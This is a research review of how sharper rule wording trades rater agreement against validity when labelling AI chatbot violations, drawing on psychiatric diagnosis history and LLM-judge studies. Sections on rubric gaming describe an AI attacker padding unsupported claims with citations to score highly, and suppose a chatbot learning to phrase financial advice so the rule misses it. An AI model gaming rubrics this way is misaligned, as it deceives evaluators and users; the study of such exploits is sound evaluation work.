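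A developer could also break a broad criterion into smaller ones that seem easier to judge. Malaquias Jr. et al. (2026), in *Prosa*, describe a method that does this repeatedly and report that it made judges more accurate and reward modelling more stable. The method also removes overlapping or conflicting criteria, so splitting may not account for all of the improvement.

Splitting criteria into smaller ones has not reliably increased agreement in more direct tests. When Han and Kim merely presented the rubric for news summaries as a list of smaller criteria, alpha fell slightly, from 0.58 to 0.56. In Huynh and colleagues' work on instructions, GPT-4o matched people better on one overall rating (tau 0.54) than on separate yes/no questions (0.46).

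Results also depend on which text the judge splits into claims. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) tested AI judges' accuracy, not their agreement with each other. The judges decided whether a reference text supported an answer fully, partly or not at all. In one dataset, half of the answers were incomplete and should have counted as partly supported. GPT-4.1 was right 72% of the time with an overall rubric. Its accuracy fell to 57% when it split the answer into claims and checked each one, because a list of the answer's claims doesn't include facts the answer left out. Its accuracy rose to 93% when it split the reference into claims and checked whether the answer covered them.

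In another dataset, where the wrong answers were common misconceptions, checking the answer's claims worked at least as well as the overall rubric. Which method did better also depended on how strict the labels were. When Zhang labelled 60 items by hand with a looser standard of completeness, checking claims beat the overall rubric even on those items.

The same problem would affect a rule that requires a disclaimer with any financial information. A judge that checked each sentence separately could approve them all even though the disclaimer was missing. It could also miss a recommendation that appears only when several sentences are read together, such as a description of index funds followed by a remark about what people in the user's position buy.

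Splitting can also remove information that the rubric's authors took for granted. One chemistry question that Rao and Callison-Burch used had separate criteria for a full and a partial explanation of the same relationship. The full explanation was worth about twice as many points, so the human graders probably treated the two as alternatives. The AI judge considered each criterion in a separate request and matched the graders on the partial one in only 16% of cases. It tended to give credit where they had not, probably because a full explanation also satisfies the wording of the partial criterion and the judge had no instruction against counting the same explanation twice.

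### Which disagreement does wording remove?

When a standard is split into short yes/no criteria, some of the criteria still require hard judgements. Rao and Callison-Burch compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash as judges on 2,793 verdicts about research reports. AI researchers had written the criteria for each question, but kappa between the two judges was only 0.53. The judges disagreed on 28% of verdicts that called for critical analysis, such as assessing strengths or limitations, and on 14–15% of verdicts about depth or enumeration, though the figures for depth and enumeration come from only 84 and 27 verdicts. Rao and Callison-Burch caution that this pattern doesn't show that rewriting the harder criteria would help.

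Essay scores show a similar contrast. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) reports a reliability of 0.82 for readers' total scores on Korean essays, but only 0.41 for creativity and 0.23 for natural phrasing. Rubric writers can ask readers to reward natural phrasing, but they can't easily list everything that makes a sentence sound natural.

Raters may also apply different thresholds even when the wording is clearer. In 452 of the 600 disagreements between Sonnet and Gemini, Gemini judged the criterion met and Sonnet did not. Random errors would have produced a more even split. Gemini probably required less evidence or interpreted the criteria more generously. Borderline examples might help such judges agree, whereas examples of an obvious pass and an obvious failure don't show where the threshold is.

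Sharper wording helps most when rule writers have anticipated a specific question and can answer it in terms that raters can check in the text. For example, a new clause could count a remark about index funds as advice if the user has mentioned their own savings. That would settle the question for raters who noticed the mention, but it wouldn't help those who missed it. Raters could also disagree about whether a user who says "money is a bit easier this year" has mentioned their savings, because the new clause needs interpreting too.

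## Does sharper wording make raters agree on the wrong thing?

Sharper wording can make raters agree on the wrong thing, because the features that are easiest to judge consistently may not be the ones the rule was meant to catch. Critics of DSM-III argue that this happened to several psychiatric diagnoses. Sharper wording doesn't always have this effect, and even when it does, a slightly wrong rule that raters apply consistently can give better labels than a vague one. Which rule is better depends on the mistakes raters make under each.

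### Antisocial personality disorder

Psychopathy was traditionally defined by personality traits. *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults* summarises the psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley's classic description, which includes a lack of remorse and empathy, shallow affection, insincerity, manipulation and superficial charm. A clinician has to infer most of these traits from how a person talks and behaves, and a manipulative patient may be good at faking remorse.

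DSM-III's developers wanted an equivalent diagnosis that clinicians could measure reliably, so they defined antisocial personality disorder by behaviour, according to *Should Behavior Harmful to Others Be a Sufficient Criterion of Mental Disorders?*. *Psychopathy and Antisocial Personality Disorder* (Psychiatric Times, 1996) lists signs that include stealing, truancy, an inconsistent work record and traffic arrests. Two clinicians who read the same file should agree on whether somebody was arrested, but could easily disagree on whether that person feels guilty about it.

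The new definition picked out a different group of people. Most people with psychopathy meet the criteria for antisocial personality disorder, but many who meet the criteria are not psychopaths. A man who played truant, stole cars and lost several jobs could qualify even if he is loyal to his friends and ashamed of his past, while a charming fraudster with no remorse and no criminal record might not.

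In the Psychiatric Times article, Robert Hare, a psychologist who studies psychopathy, recalls being asked about a 1992 FBI report on people who killed police officers. The report found that nearly half of them qualified as having an antisocial personality. Hare assumed the report meant the DSM disorder and thought the finding unremarkable. Many criminals will meet a definition that counts antisocial acts, so the diagnosis does little to distinguish these killers from other offenders.

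The psychiatrists preparing the next edition shared some of these doubts. *Psychopathy and the DSM—IV Criteria for Antisocial Personality Disorder* reports that their work group thought the criteria were too long and cumbersome, and was concerned that they focused on antisocial behaviour instead of the traits central to psychopathy.

The two concepts still overlap considerably. *What should be done with antisocial personality disorder* reports that psychopathy, antisocial personality disorder and a similar ICD diagnosis generally share more than half of their variance, which corresponds to correlations above about 0.71 (the square root of one half). Measurement error lowers such correlations, so the underlying concepts may be closer than this figure suggests. But if the true correlation were 0.71, it would not rise even if every clinician agreed on every case of antisocial personality disorder.

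Hare's own work suggests that psychiatrists could have kept the traits. The revised Psychopathy Checklist has 20 items, including glibness, grandiosity and pathological lying. A rater interviews the person, studies their records and scores each item 0, 1 or 2 according to written criteria. In research, trained raters generally agree well on the total score. Explicit criteria and training can therefore make traits measurable too, but the assessment takes far more time than a routine diagnosis allows.

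The checklist is an imperfect counterexample. Raters tend to agree less about its emotional and interpersonal items than about its behavioural ones. In court, experts hired by opposing sides have given noticeably different scores. According to the Spanish prevalence study, Hare's model also gives more weight to criminality and a deviant lifestyle than Cleckley's did. Some of the checklist's reliability may therefore come from the same shift towards behaviour that its supporters criticise in DSM-III.

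### Schizophrenia and depression

Nancy Andreasen, a psychiatrist who helped develop DSM-III, criticised its effects in *DSM and the Death of Phenomenology in America* (2007). Eugen Bleuler, who coined the word "schizophrenia", considered disordered thinking and blunted emotion central to the illness, and hallucinations and delusions secondary. DSM-III emphasised hallucinations and delusions, partly because clinicians agree more easily on whether a patient has them. A patient either reports a voice commenting on their behaviour or doesn't, but there is no clear line between blunted emotion and ordinary reserve.

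DSM-III kept some of Bleuler's symptoms, since a patient could also qualify through disordered speech combined with blunted emotion. Later editions partly corrected the emphasis. The 1987 revision, DSM-III-R, made blunted emotion a main symptom in its own right, and DSM-IV added loss of motivation and poverty of speech. DSM-5 stopped giving commenting voices special weight, partly because they also occur in other disorders. In the early 1980s, Andreasen had also developed a rating scale for symptoms such as blunted emotion and found that trained raters could use it reliably, so the harder symptoms could still be measured, as with psychopathy.

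It is hard to say how much validity the DSM-III criteria lost, because psychiatrists have no independent test for schizophrenia that would show whether Bleuler was right about its central symptoms. Montero-Espinoza (2025), in *Rethinking psychiatric symptoms*, explains that the DSM-III task force saw validation as a later step and hoped better reliability would lead to it. Reliability improved, but evidence for validity lagged behind, and psychiatrists came to treat the manual as the final authority anyway.

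People can also agree on a symptom's name but define it differently. Montero-Espinoza gives the example of anhedonia, a reduced ability to feel pleasure. The developers of one set of scales tried to exclude the kind that occurs in depression. The same person could therefore have anhedonia on one scale but not on another, even if raters used both perfectly.

Diagnosing depression in grieving people involves a more direct choice between reliability and validity. Under DSM-IV, clinicians were generally not supposed to diagnose major depression in the two months after a loved one died. Some critics wanted to extend this exception to other severe losses, while others wanted to abolish it, partly because more exceptions would make diagnosis less reliable. Nesse and Stein accepted that abolishing it would increase reliability but objected that bereavement is not a mental disorder. The exception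 was removed in DSM-5 in 2013.

Opponents of the exception also argued that depression after bereavement is clinically no different from other depression. If they were right, removing the exception did not make the diagnosis less valid. Both sides could accept the same facts about reliability and still disagree about what the diagnosis should cover.

Sparrow's financial-advice rule has an exception for general questions about investment. Deleting the exception would probably increase agreement, because raters would no longer have to decide what counts as general. But the chatbot would then break the rule by explaining what a bond is.

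### The attenuation paradox

By Spearman's formula, more reliable labels have a higher maximum possible correlation with the right answer, as long as they keep measuring the same thing. In 1954 the psychologist Jane Loevinger described an exception in psychological testing, which she called the attenuation paradox. Making a test's questions more consistent with one another can, beyond a certain point, make the total score less valid.

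In the extreme case, where some students get every exam question right and the rest get every question wrong, the questions are perfectly consistent, but the exam can only separate students into two groups. Questions of varying difficulty would be less consistent but would reveal more about each student.

The same can happen with raters. Suppose a chatbot's replies about money have four equally common levels of seriousness, from 0 for plain information to 3 for telling the user to sell their home and buy one company's shares. Three raters can all see the true level, but one reports a violation from level 1, another from level 2 and the third only at level 3. The developer then rewrites the rule so that all three report a violation from level 2.

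| True seriousness | "Violation" votes before the rewrite | "Violation" votes after the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |

Average agreement between two raters rises from 67% to 100%. But the correlation between the number of votes and the true seriousness falls from 1.00 to 0.89, because levels 0 and 1 now get the same number of votes, as do levels 2 and 3. A reward model trained on the new labels would penalise a mild recommendation as heavily as advice to sell the family home.

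This loss matters only if the developer wants to measure seriousness. If the developer only needs to know whether a reply reaches level 2, a majority vote gives the right answer with either wording, and a single rater is enough with the new one.

### A worked example

A more common problem is that the sharper rule misclassifies some responses. Consider a hypothetical example in which 200 of 1,000 dialogues break the rule against financial advice, judged by the developer's purpose in writing it.

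Under the broad rule, "Do not offer financial advice", each rater gives the wrong label in 15% of dialogues, independently of the others. Raw agreement is therefore 0.85² + 0.15², or 74.5%.

The developer then replaces the broad rule with a sharper one: "Do not name a financial product and tell the user to buy, sell or keep it." Raters misread this rule in only 2% of dialogues, so they agree 96.1% of the time.

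However, the new wording doesn't quite match its purpose. It doesn't cover 30% of the real breaches, such as a reply that describes index funds and adds that people in the user's position usually choose them. It also forbids 5% of the harmless replies, which might include a translation of an advertisement that tells readers to buy gold. Even a rater who applied the text perfectly would be wrong about 60 real breaches and 40 harmless dialogues, or 10% of the total.

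A single rater gives the right label if they read the text correctly where it is right, or misread it where it is wrong:

0.98 × 0.90 + 0.02 × 0.10 = 88.4%

| | Broad rule | Sharp rule |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two raters | 74.5% | 96.1% |
| Kappa | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of one rater | 85.0% | 88.4% |
| Accuracy of a majority of three | 93.9% | 89.9% |
| Accuracy of a majority of five | 97.3% | 90.0% |

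The sharp rule is better with one rater per dialogue, because it removes more error than it adds, but the broad rule is better with three or more. Voting cancels the raters' scattered mistakes, but it can't correct the 100 dialogues for which the sharp rule's wording gives the wrong answer. A majority of five makes about 27 mistakes under the broad rule and 100 under the sharp one.

With enough single labels, a reward model trained under the broad rule could also average out those mistakes and identify nearly every real breach, but it would match a single rater's test labels only 85% of the time. A model that learned the sharply worded rule perfectly would match its raters 98% of the time but judge only 90% of dialogues correctly, so a developer who compared the two test scores would choose the worse model.

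The broad rule's advantage depends on raters making errors independently. In the next table, each rater still has a 15% error rate under the broad rule, but the errors are distributed differently.

| Errors under the broad rule | Agreement between two raters | Accuracy of a majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely in every dialogue, and independent | 74.5% | 97.3% |
| Raters split evenly on 30% of dialogues and are all right about the rest | 85.0% | 85.0% |
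| All raters are wrong about the same 10% of dialogues and make occasional independent slips elsewhere | 90.6% | 89.9% |

In the second case the sharp rule is clearly better, and in the third the two rules are almost equal. The second case may be the most realistic for financial advice, since careful raters probably agree on the obvious dialogues and disagree about remarks like the one about index funds. Someone still has to decide what the rule means for those remarks, and sharper wording records that decision.

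### Rules that an AI system rewrote

He et al. also checked whether their revised rules had kept their meaning. The rule on torture had changed from a duty to "discourage and oppose" it to a ban on promoting or condoning it. If a chatbot explains to a student how a medieval rack worked and adds no comment, the response fails the original rule, at least on a literal reading, but satisfies the revision.

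Seven annotators scored each revision 1 if it mostly preserved the original meaning, 0 if they were unsure and −1 if it changed the meaning significantly. The torture revision averaged 0.43. It passed the check because a majority gave it a 1, but at least one annotator gave it a −1. The chosen revisions of the two rules about risks to humanity both averaged 1.00.

Another version of the torture rule required the chatbot to "explicitly condemn and firmly oppose" torture, and all seven annotators thought it kept the original meaning. He et al. chose the weaker version because it had the lowest disagreement among the revisions that passed the check. They therefore gave up some fidelity to the original meaning for consistency.

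Rewriting without a penalty for large edits had worse results. The prompting-based method's revisions failed the majority check for four of the five rules. It turned the rule about minimising long-term risks for humanity into a requirement to include an original song or rhyme promoting safe behaviour. Judges could easily agree on whether a response contained a song, but a response about nuclear safety would fail for not having one. Its version of the torture rule prohibited even describing torture, which would rule out the student's history lesson.

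The annotators' check is also limited because they compared the wording of the rules and did not judge conversations under each version. Two sentences can seem equivalent but lead to different judgments in an unusual case. He and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee that a revision matches the rule-maker's intent.

### Do precise criteria make gaming easier?

A chatbot in training will tend to exploit any gap between a criterion's wording and its purpose. Roy and colleagues tested how easily an AI attacker could find such gaps in rubrics produced by six automatic methods. For each criterion, the attacker made 500 attempts to write a response that would score highly while violating the criterion's intent. An AI judge scored the responses from 0 to 10, and a separate AI verifier classified those scoring at least 7 as genuine or exploits. The exploit rate is the share of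 attempts classified as exploits.

| Method that produced the rubric | Agreement between three AI judges (alpha) | Exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| AgentEval | 0.58 | 33.0% |
| Inverse CAI | 0.56 | 51.7% |
| PReMISE, before repair | 0.53 | 46.4% |
| AutoRule | 0.51 | 50.2% |
| CritiQ | 0.36 | 43.9% |
| Auto-Rubric | 0.32 | 29.7% |

Rubrics with high agreement could still be easy to exploit. Judges agreed almost equally often under AgentEval's and Inverse CAI's rubrics, but Inverse CAI's was much easier to exploit. The rubric with the lowest agreement also had the lowest exploit rate. Across the six methods, the correlation between agreement (alpha) and exploit rate is about +0.4, which is too weak to mean much with so few methods.

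Roy and colleagues suggest that precise criteria are easier to exploit because they give an attacker a definite target. For example, one PReMISE criterion requires a response to base its claims on reported evidence or established mechanisms. An attacker can imitate this by adding citations and technical vocabulary to claims that the evidence doesn't support, whereas a criterion that only requires helpfulness doesn't show which features to imitate.

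This explanation is plausible, but a low exploit rate can have other causes. Auto-Rubric's criteria were so narrow that they applied to only about 3% of prompts in one dataset, which gave the attacker few chances to exploit them. A vague criterion may also look safer than it is, because it is hard for a verifier to prove that a response violated an intention nobody stated clearly.

Precise wording can also close gaps in the criteria. Roy and colleagues collected cases where the judge made mistakes and had a language model repair the criteria with a fixed set of edits. One kind of edit adds an instruction not to reward superficial features, such as headings that add no meaning. Another limits the score of any response with a serious fault, such as a false claim. A third describes a known trick, for example by stating that listing paper titles without discussing their content doesn't show expertise.

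Repairs that tried to preserve agreement reduced the exploit rate from 46.4% to 36.0%, while alpha fell only from 0.531 to 0.519. When the researchers minimised exploits without trying to preserve agreement, the exploit rate fell to 29.9% and alpha to 0.488. The first set of repairs barely changed accuracy at predicting human preferences, which went from 65.0% to 64.9%, so a developer who tested the rubrics only on ordinary responses would have missed the improvement.

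The exact rates are uncertain because AI models played every role. On 42 responses that three people also labelled, the verifier reported 22 exploits, 16 of which matched the human majority, and missed 3. Roy and colleagues intend the method for rubrics that predict people's preferences, and they exclude rules that should override preferences, such as safety limits. A test on violation labels might find different rates, though an attacker could exploit a rule about financial advice in much the same way.

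### Agreement that comes from a shared checklist

Raters who use the same checklist may agree because it directs them all to the same features. Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) studied this in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* by having three AI judges, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, score pieces of writing. When each judge wrote its own rubric, the average correlation between their scores was only about 0.24. Giving them the same names for the dimensions of quality, without explaining the names, restored 62% of the total agreement.

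The experiment shows that much of the judges' agreement depended on the format of the rubric, so high agreement between judges with a common checklist is weak evidence that they would agree about quality in general. The low correlation doesn't prove that the judges had no common idea of good writing, because judges with different rubrics were partly answering different questions and would have scored differently even with the same standards.

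One writing task was a pitch to investors for an education company in China. Claude gave one response 9.3 out of 10 and Gemini gave it 9.9, praising its professional style and confident projections. The plan depended on for-profit school tutoring, which China had banned in 2021. The judges then had to recall relevant knowledge, consider their own likely biases and write a new rubric before scoring. Claude lowered its score to 6.5 and GPT-5.1 gave 3.7, while Gemini stayed at 9.9. Agreement fell, although two judges now took account of a serious fault in the plan.

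Song and colleagues found lower agreement more generally with this procedure. The average correlation between judges fell from 0.64 to 0.43 for one model's writing and from 0.67 to 0.53 for another's. They conclude that much of the original agreement came from superficial features such as fluency and formatting. That is probably part of the explanation, but each judge also wrote its own rubric in the new procedure, and differences between the rubrics would lower agreement by themselves. The correlation rose, however, by 0.22 for educational writing and 0.27 for academic writing, where the judges could draw on established professional standards.

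Replacing a judgement with a count can raise agreement even more. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) evaluated chatbots that offer emotional support. Rewriting a rubric so that judges could count features cut the spread between strong AI judges' scores by 85% but hardly helped a weak judge. The paper treats disagreement that disappears after such a rewrite as a fault in the instrument.

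The rewrite could also have changed what the judges were measuring, as happened when psychiatrists counted antisocial acts instead of assessing remorse. The reported figures can't rule this out, because the evaluation method is designed not to rely on human ratings. When the researchers compared their judges' scores with human ratings of real support conversations, the rank correlation was only about 0.40, or 0.15 on a measure that handles tied ratings better. Those figures don't concern the countable rewrite specifically, but they are a reason not to treat agreement between the judges as proof of validity.

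### Facts, violations and literal readings

Asking people about facts can produce different labels from asking them whether a rule was broken. Balagopalan and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Judging Facts, Judging Norms*. Some participants answered factual questions, such as whether a dog in a photograph looked aggressive. Others saw a housing policy that banned aggressive dogs and decided whether the dog violated it. The researchers then used the factual answers to work out which dogs would violate the policy.

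The factual answers implied more violations than people reported when they judged the policy directly, so models trained on the factual labels were stricter. People who know their answer could keep a pet out of somebody's home may require stronger evidence of aggression, or may allow for circumstances the policy doesn't mention.

This matters for systems like OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards, which split a policy into factual propositions. A rater could confirm that a reply mentions index funds and that the user has described their savings, but not consider the reply financial advice. A formula that treated those two facts as a violation would be stricter than the rater. The experiment shows that a developer can't assume labels built from factual judgments are interchangeable with direct judgments of whether a rule was broken. This doesn't necessarily make the stricter labels wrong, because some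 rule-makers want strict enforcement.

Pressure to agree can lead people to read rules more literally. In *Coordination and Expertise Foster Legal Textualism*, Hannikainen and colleagues (2022) gave people in 15 countries cases in which a rule's wording and its purpose pointed to different answers. Participants tended to follow the wording, and legal experts did so more strongly than other people. In a further experiment, giving pairs of participants an incentive to match each other's answers without communicating made them follow the wording more closely.

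Following the literal wording is sensible in that situation because both players can see the text, but neither knows how the other would interpret the rule's purpose. Raters may reason the same way if a developer pays them for matching their colleagues or removes those who often dissent. These incentives could raise agreement without making anyone better at recognising the behaviour the rule was meant to prevent.

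### When does agreement cost accuracy?

The worked example gives a general condition. Let t be the share of dialogues in which the sharp rule gives the wrong answer even when raters read it correctly. Let s be the share in which most raters would be wrong under the broad rule. When many ratings are averaged, sharper wording lowers accuracy if:

t > s

In the original example, t was 10% and s was 0, so the sharp rule was worse than the broad one. When all raters were wrong about the same 10% of dialogues under the broad rule, s was also 10% and the broad rule lost its advantage. For single labels, each rater's own mistakes also count, which is why the sharp rule was better with one rater.

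A sharp rule has a low t when its purpose is close to something raters can see in the text. For example, a clear list of claims to have a human body would cover almost everything that a rule against such claims is for. t is likely to be higher when the purpose depends on intentions, context or the combined effect of several sentences. Writers can increase t further by choosing features because they are easy to count, as DSM-III's developers did for antisocial personality disorder.

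The value of s depends on whether raters understand the rule's purpose. It is low if they mostly recognise violations and make scattered mistakes, and high if most of them share a misconception. When raters are evenly divided, a majority vote is little better than tossing a coin, so even an imperfect ruling on the disputed cases may improve the labels.

Agreement between raters does not measure t or s. Under the sharp rule in the example, agreement depends only on how often raters misread the text, so it would be 96.1% whether the text misclassified 1% of dialogues or 30%.

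Training can also increase t even if the rule doesn't change. Suppose the chatbot learns to phrase all of its financial advice in ways the sharp text doesn't cover, while the number of real breaches stays at 200. Applying the text would then give the wrong answer for all 200 breaches and the same 40 harmless replies, raising t from 10% to 24%. The raters would still agree 96.1% of the time.

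## What can be done about disagreement that wording does not remove?

Developers can explain a rule's purpose, give raters decided cases to follow, record the disagreement in the label, or have somebody settle the disputed items. In one study, decided cases made both people and AI judges considerably more accurate, though for people the gain mostly depended on being required to follow them. Recording disagreement can lower a model's confidence on disputed items, but it has not made models more accurate on them. Having somebody settle the disputes gives every item a definite label, but that label may reflect one person's standard.

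### Explaining what a rule is for

No rule can anticipate every case, so some writers describe what they want to identify and leave the rest to the reader's judgement. The World Health Organization did this in ICD-11, the successor to the classification that Boberg and colleagues used. Its guidelines describe the essential features of each disorder and its boundary with normal experience, and they mostly avoid strict symptom counts. According to *Do We Need a Novel Framework for Classifying Psychopathology?*, the organisation wanted the manual to be useful to clinicians and applicable worldwide, as well as valid.

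*A critique of International Classification of Diseases 11th Revision criteria* reports that about 19,000 health professionals from 165 countries took part in the field studies. In separate reliability studies, two clinicians attended the same interview and each made a diagnosis. Reed and colleagues published the main results for adults in 2018, covering 1,806 patients in 13 countries. Kappa ranged from 0.45 for dysthymic disorder, a long-lasting mild depression, to 0.88 for social anxiety disorder.

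These figures are high for guidelines that leave so much to judgement, but they come from joint interviews, so they are best compared with the 0.78 from joint interviews in the DSM-III trials. Joint interviews also resemble violation labelling more closely than separate interviews do, because raters usually read the same transcript. The ICD-11 trial had no group using strict criteria, so it can't show which kind of guideline works better, but it does show that clinicians with the same information can often agree without counting symptoms.

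Prototype matching leaves even more to judgement. In its formal version, the clinician rates how closely a patient resembles the typical case, for example from 1 (no resemblance) to 5 (a perfect example). In the first Rio de Janeiro study, Rocha Neto and colleagues found that 32 of 36 prototype diagnoses of schizophrenia and related disorders met ICD-10 criteria, but only 12 of 19 diagnoses of personality disorder did. These figures measure agreement between prototype diagnoses and written criteria, not agreement between clinicians.

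A developer could similarly describe a typical breach of the financial-advice rule and ask raters how closely each reply resembles it. This should work well for a reply that tells a user to buy one company's shares, but less well for the remark about index funds, which resembles both typical advice and typical information.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's constitution for Claude listed principles, while the January 2026 version explains why Claude should act in certain ways and keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. Anthropic wrote it to shape Claude's behaviour, and nobody appears to have published a measurement of its effect on agreement between raters.

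Raters who know the reasons for a rule may make fewer shared mistakes about its purpose, but may also weigh those reasons differently. When He and colleagues told models how to read rules from the 2023 constitution, disagreement decreased for some rules but not for others. A direct test would give two groups of raters the same conversations, one group with the listed principles and the other with the explanations. It should compare the groups' agreement and their accuracy on cases that the authors had already decided.

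### Giving raters decided cases

Even when raters are unsure how a ruling on a reply about index funds applies to a reply about government bonds, they may be able to say whether the two replies are alike in the ways that matter. *Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) presents a method based on such comparisons, modelled on how courts use precedents.

Software retrieves past cases (15 in the main experiment) whose text is close in meaning to the new case. The rater marks each one as a precedent if it is similar enough to support the same decision, or as not applicable if it is not. The decisions in the chosen precedents then determine the new decision. The rater judges only similarity and never directly decides whether the new case breaks a rule.

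Chen and Zhang asked 35 members of three Reddit communities to decide whether moderators should keep or remove comments. Another 60 people, from two groups with different experience of toxic content, rated social media posts for toxicity on a five-point scale. In the comparison condition, people used the existing written guidelines. The researchers also ran both conditions with a language model as the rater. They counted a decision as accurate if it matched the one already on record for that community or group.

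| Task and group | Gain over written rules, people | Gain over written rules, language model |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, people who had seen toxic content but not been its target | 16.7 points | 23.6 points |
| Toxicity, people who had seen it and been its target | 19.1 points | 20.8 points |
| Moderation, Coronavirus community | 23.3 points | 23.9 points |
| Moderation, Games community | 16.0 points | 32.9 points |
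| Moderation, AmItheAsshole community | 3.3 points (not significant) | 10.6 points (not significant) |

People also gave their own verdicts after reviewing the precedents, without having to follow them. In the four groups where binding precedents had helped, these free verdicts were not significantly more accurate than verdicts based on the written rules. Showing people similar cases was apparently not enough to improve accuracy. The exception was the AmItheAsshole community, where free verdicts were 20 points more accurate than verdicts based on the written rules. Chen and Zhang suspect that this is because the community moderates doubtful comments leniently.

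The measure of accuracy favours precedents to some extent, because past decisions reflect any habits of a community's moderators that the written guidelines don't mention. This helps when the past decisions are right, but when they are wrong, each mistake spreads to similar cases. The study also measured how well decisions matched the record, not how often raters agreed with each other.

Setting up precedents takes work, because somebody has to decide the first cases carefully. A handful may not be enough. Accuracy was unpredictable when the software retrieved only one or three cases, and for the Games community it was still improving at ten. Retrieval can also miss the distinction that matters. A search for text similar to the index-fund remark might mostly return harmless explanations of index funds, because they use the same vocabulary.

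### Keeping disagreement in the label

A developer can also train a reward model on the share of raters who reported a violation, called a soft label, instead of on a single verdict. Suppose 70% of a large pool of raters would call a certain kind of remark a violation. A majority of three raters will call it one 78% of the time, and a majority of five 84% of the time. A model trained on majority votes will therefore learn to overestimate the share of raters who see a violation. A model trained on soft labels or on every individual rating would learn to predict 70% on average.

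A per-rater model learns to predict each rater's answers separately. This retains who gave which answer, which soft labels don't record. In jury learning, the developer also chooses whose predicted answers count and how much weight each group receives. For the financial-advice rule, a developer might give half the weight to raters with legal training and half to ordinary users.

Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, tested the first two methods on HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 online posts, each labelled by three crowdworkers as hate speech, offensive or normal. They trained the same small language model in three ways: on majority votes, on soft labels, and with a separate output for each of 106 annotators, averaging the predictions from those outputs. They looked especially at boundary posts, on which annotators split only between "hate speech"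 and "offensive". These made up 405 of the 950 disputed posts in the test set.

| | Majority vote | Soft labels | Per-rater model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on posts where annotators agreed | 80% | 80% | 83% |
| Accuracy on boundary posts | 60% | 61% | 55% |
| Average confidence when wrong about a boundary post | 71% | 65% | 50% |

Soft labels made no significant difference to accuracy on the boundary posts, and the per-rater model did worse. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that developers have to deal with the disagreement when they design the annotation task.

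The low accuracy reflects the test as much as the models, because the "right" answer for each boundary post was the majority of only three annotators. If a larger pool would split evenly on a post, no training method can predict the majority of three more than half the time. The fall in confidence is more useful, because a developer could use it to decide which verdicts to send to a person. But the comparison covers only wrong answers, and averaging many separate predictions tends to lower confidence on right answers too.

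The annotators also highlighted the words that justified their labels. In 58% of pairs who labelled a boundary post differently, more than half of the words that either person highlighted were highlighted by both. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. This suggests that many annotators noticed the same evidence but applied different thresholds.

Muhumuza and colleagues did not test jury learning, because HateXplain has no information about its annotators' backgrounds. Jury learning also needs many labels from each rater. Its main advantage is that the developer has to state openly whose judgement the reward model reflects, whereas with a majority vote this depends on who happened to be hired. Jury learning does not help the developer decide who should be on the jury.

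### When several answers are defensible

Even a soft label loses information if each rater has to choose one answer. Raters may split evenly between "violation" and "no violation" because they firmly disagree, or because most of them think both answers are reasonable and pick one. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) propose asking raters to select every answer they consider reasonable. They prove that a developer can't reconstruct these sets from single choices unless the instructions specify what to do in doubtful cases. One way to specify this is to add a "maybe" option for cases where both answers seem reasonable.

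The problem matters most when a developer is choosing an AI judge by its agreement with people. Consider an invented set of 100 conversations.

| Conversations | People choose | Judge A chooses | Judge B chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 clear violations | Violation | Violation | Violation in 10, no violation in 10 |
| 60 clearly harmless | No violation | No violation | No violation |
| 20 where both answers are reasonable | No violation | Violation | No violation |

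Judge A agrees with people on 80 conversations and Judge B on 90, so the developer would choose Judge B, even though it misses half of the clear violations. Judge A is right about every clear case and differs from people only in which answer it picks when unsure. If everyone had selected all the answers they considered reasonable, Judge A would have matched people perfectly.

Guerdan and colleagues tested nine language models on 11 rating tasks and found that judges chosen by the usual method performed up to 31% worse than those chosen by the new method. In rating the toxicity of online comments, the usual method ranked Claude Sonnet 3.5 first and Mistral Small second from last, but the new method ranked Mistral Small first. Both models are now outdated.

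That reversal depends on what share of the people who answered "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". Guerdan and colleagues had to assume this share because each rating in the toxicity data was a single choice. In an early version of the analysis with five judges, Sonnet matched people's decisions best if the share was 20% or less, and Mistral Small did if it was 30% or 40%. A developer can avoid this guess by asking raters of a small sample for every answer they find reasonable.

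Better instructions can also save money. In the study's simulations, one rating per item was as good as three for choosing a judge if the instructions covered how to handle doubtful cases.

Someone still has to decide how to treat a conversation that is a violation on one reasonable reading and harmless on another. Guerdan and colleagues leave this decision to whoever uses the judge, because the consequences of error differ. A developer might penalise any reply that could reasonably count as help with a weapon, but penalise financial advice only when no reasonable rater would excuse it.

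### Adjudicating or discarding disputed items

An adjudicator settles the items on which raters disagree. In TenetBench, three specialists rated each answer and one adjudicator resolved their remaining disagreements. Anichkov and colleagues acknowledge that about a quarter of the ratings of whether an answer broke a professional code went to that one person.

The adjudicated labels for harmless requests contain fewer violations than majority voting would have produced, so at least 35 times the adjudicator must have overruled a majority that reported a violation. Those rulings may well have been correct, but a reward model trained on them would learn the adjudicator's threshold for a violation rather than the specialists'.

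Adjudication can also make an AI judge look better. In TenetBench, the judge's agreement with the adjudicated labels had an AC1 of about 0.92, compared with 0.73 to 0.84 between pairs of specialists. Part of the difference is legitimate, because an adjudicated label contains fewer slips than one specialist's rating. It may also be easier to match one person's consistent standard than three people's different ones.

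Adjudication makes most sense when the adjudicator wrote the rule or can speak for those who did. That person can settle what the rule means, whereas another hired rater can only add an opinion. A second adjudicator could decide some of the same cases without seeing the first rulings, to show how far the labels depend on one person. Anichkov and colleagues ran this kind of check on a different task, in which one reader had judged which clauses a written answer could break. A second reader judged 162 clauses blind and agreed with the first on 88% of them.

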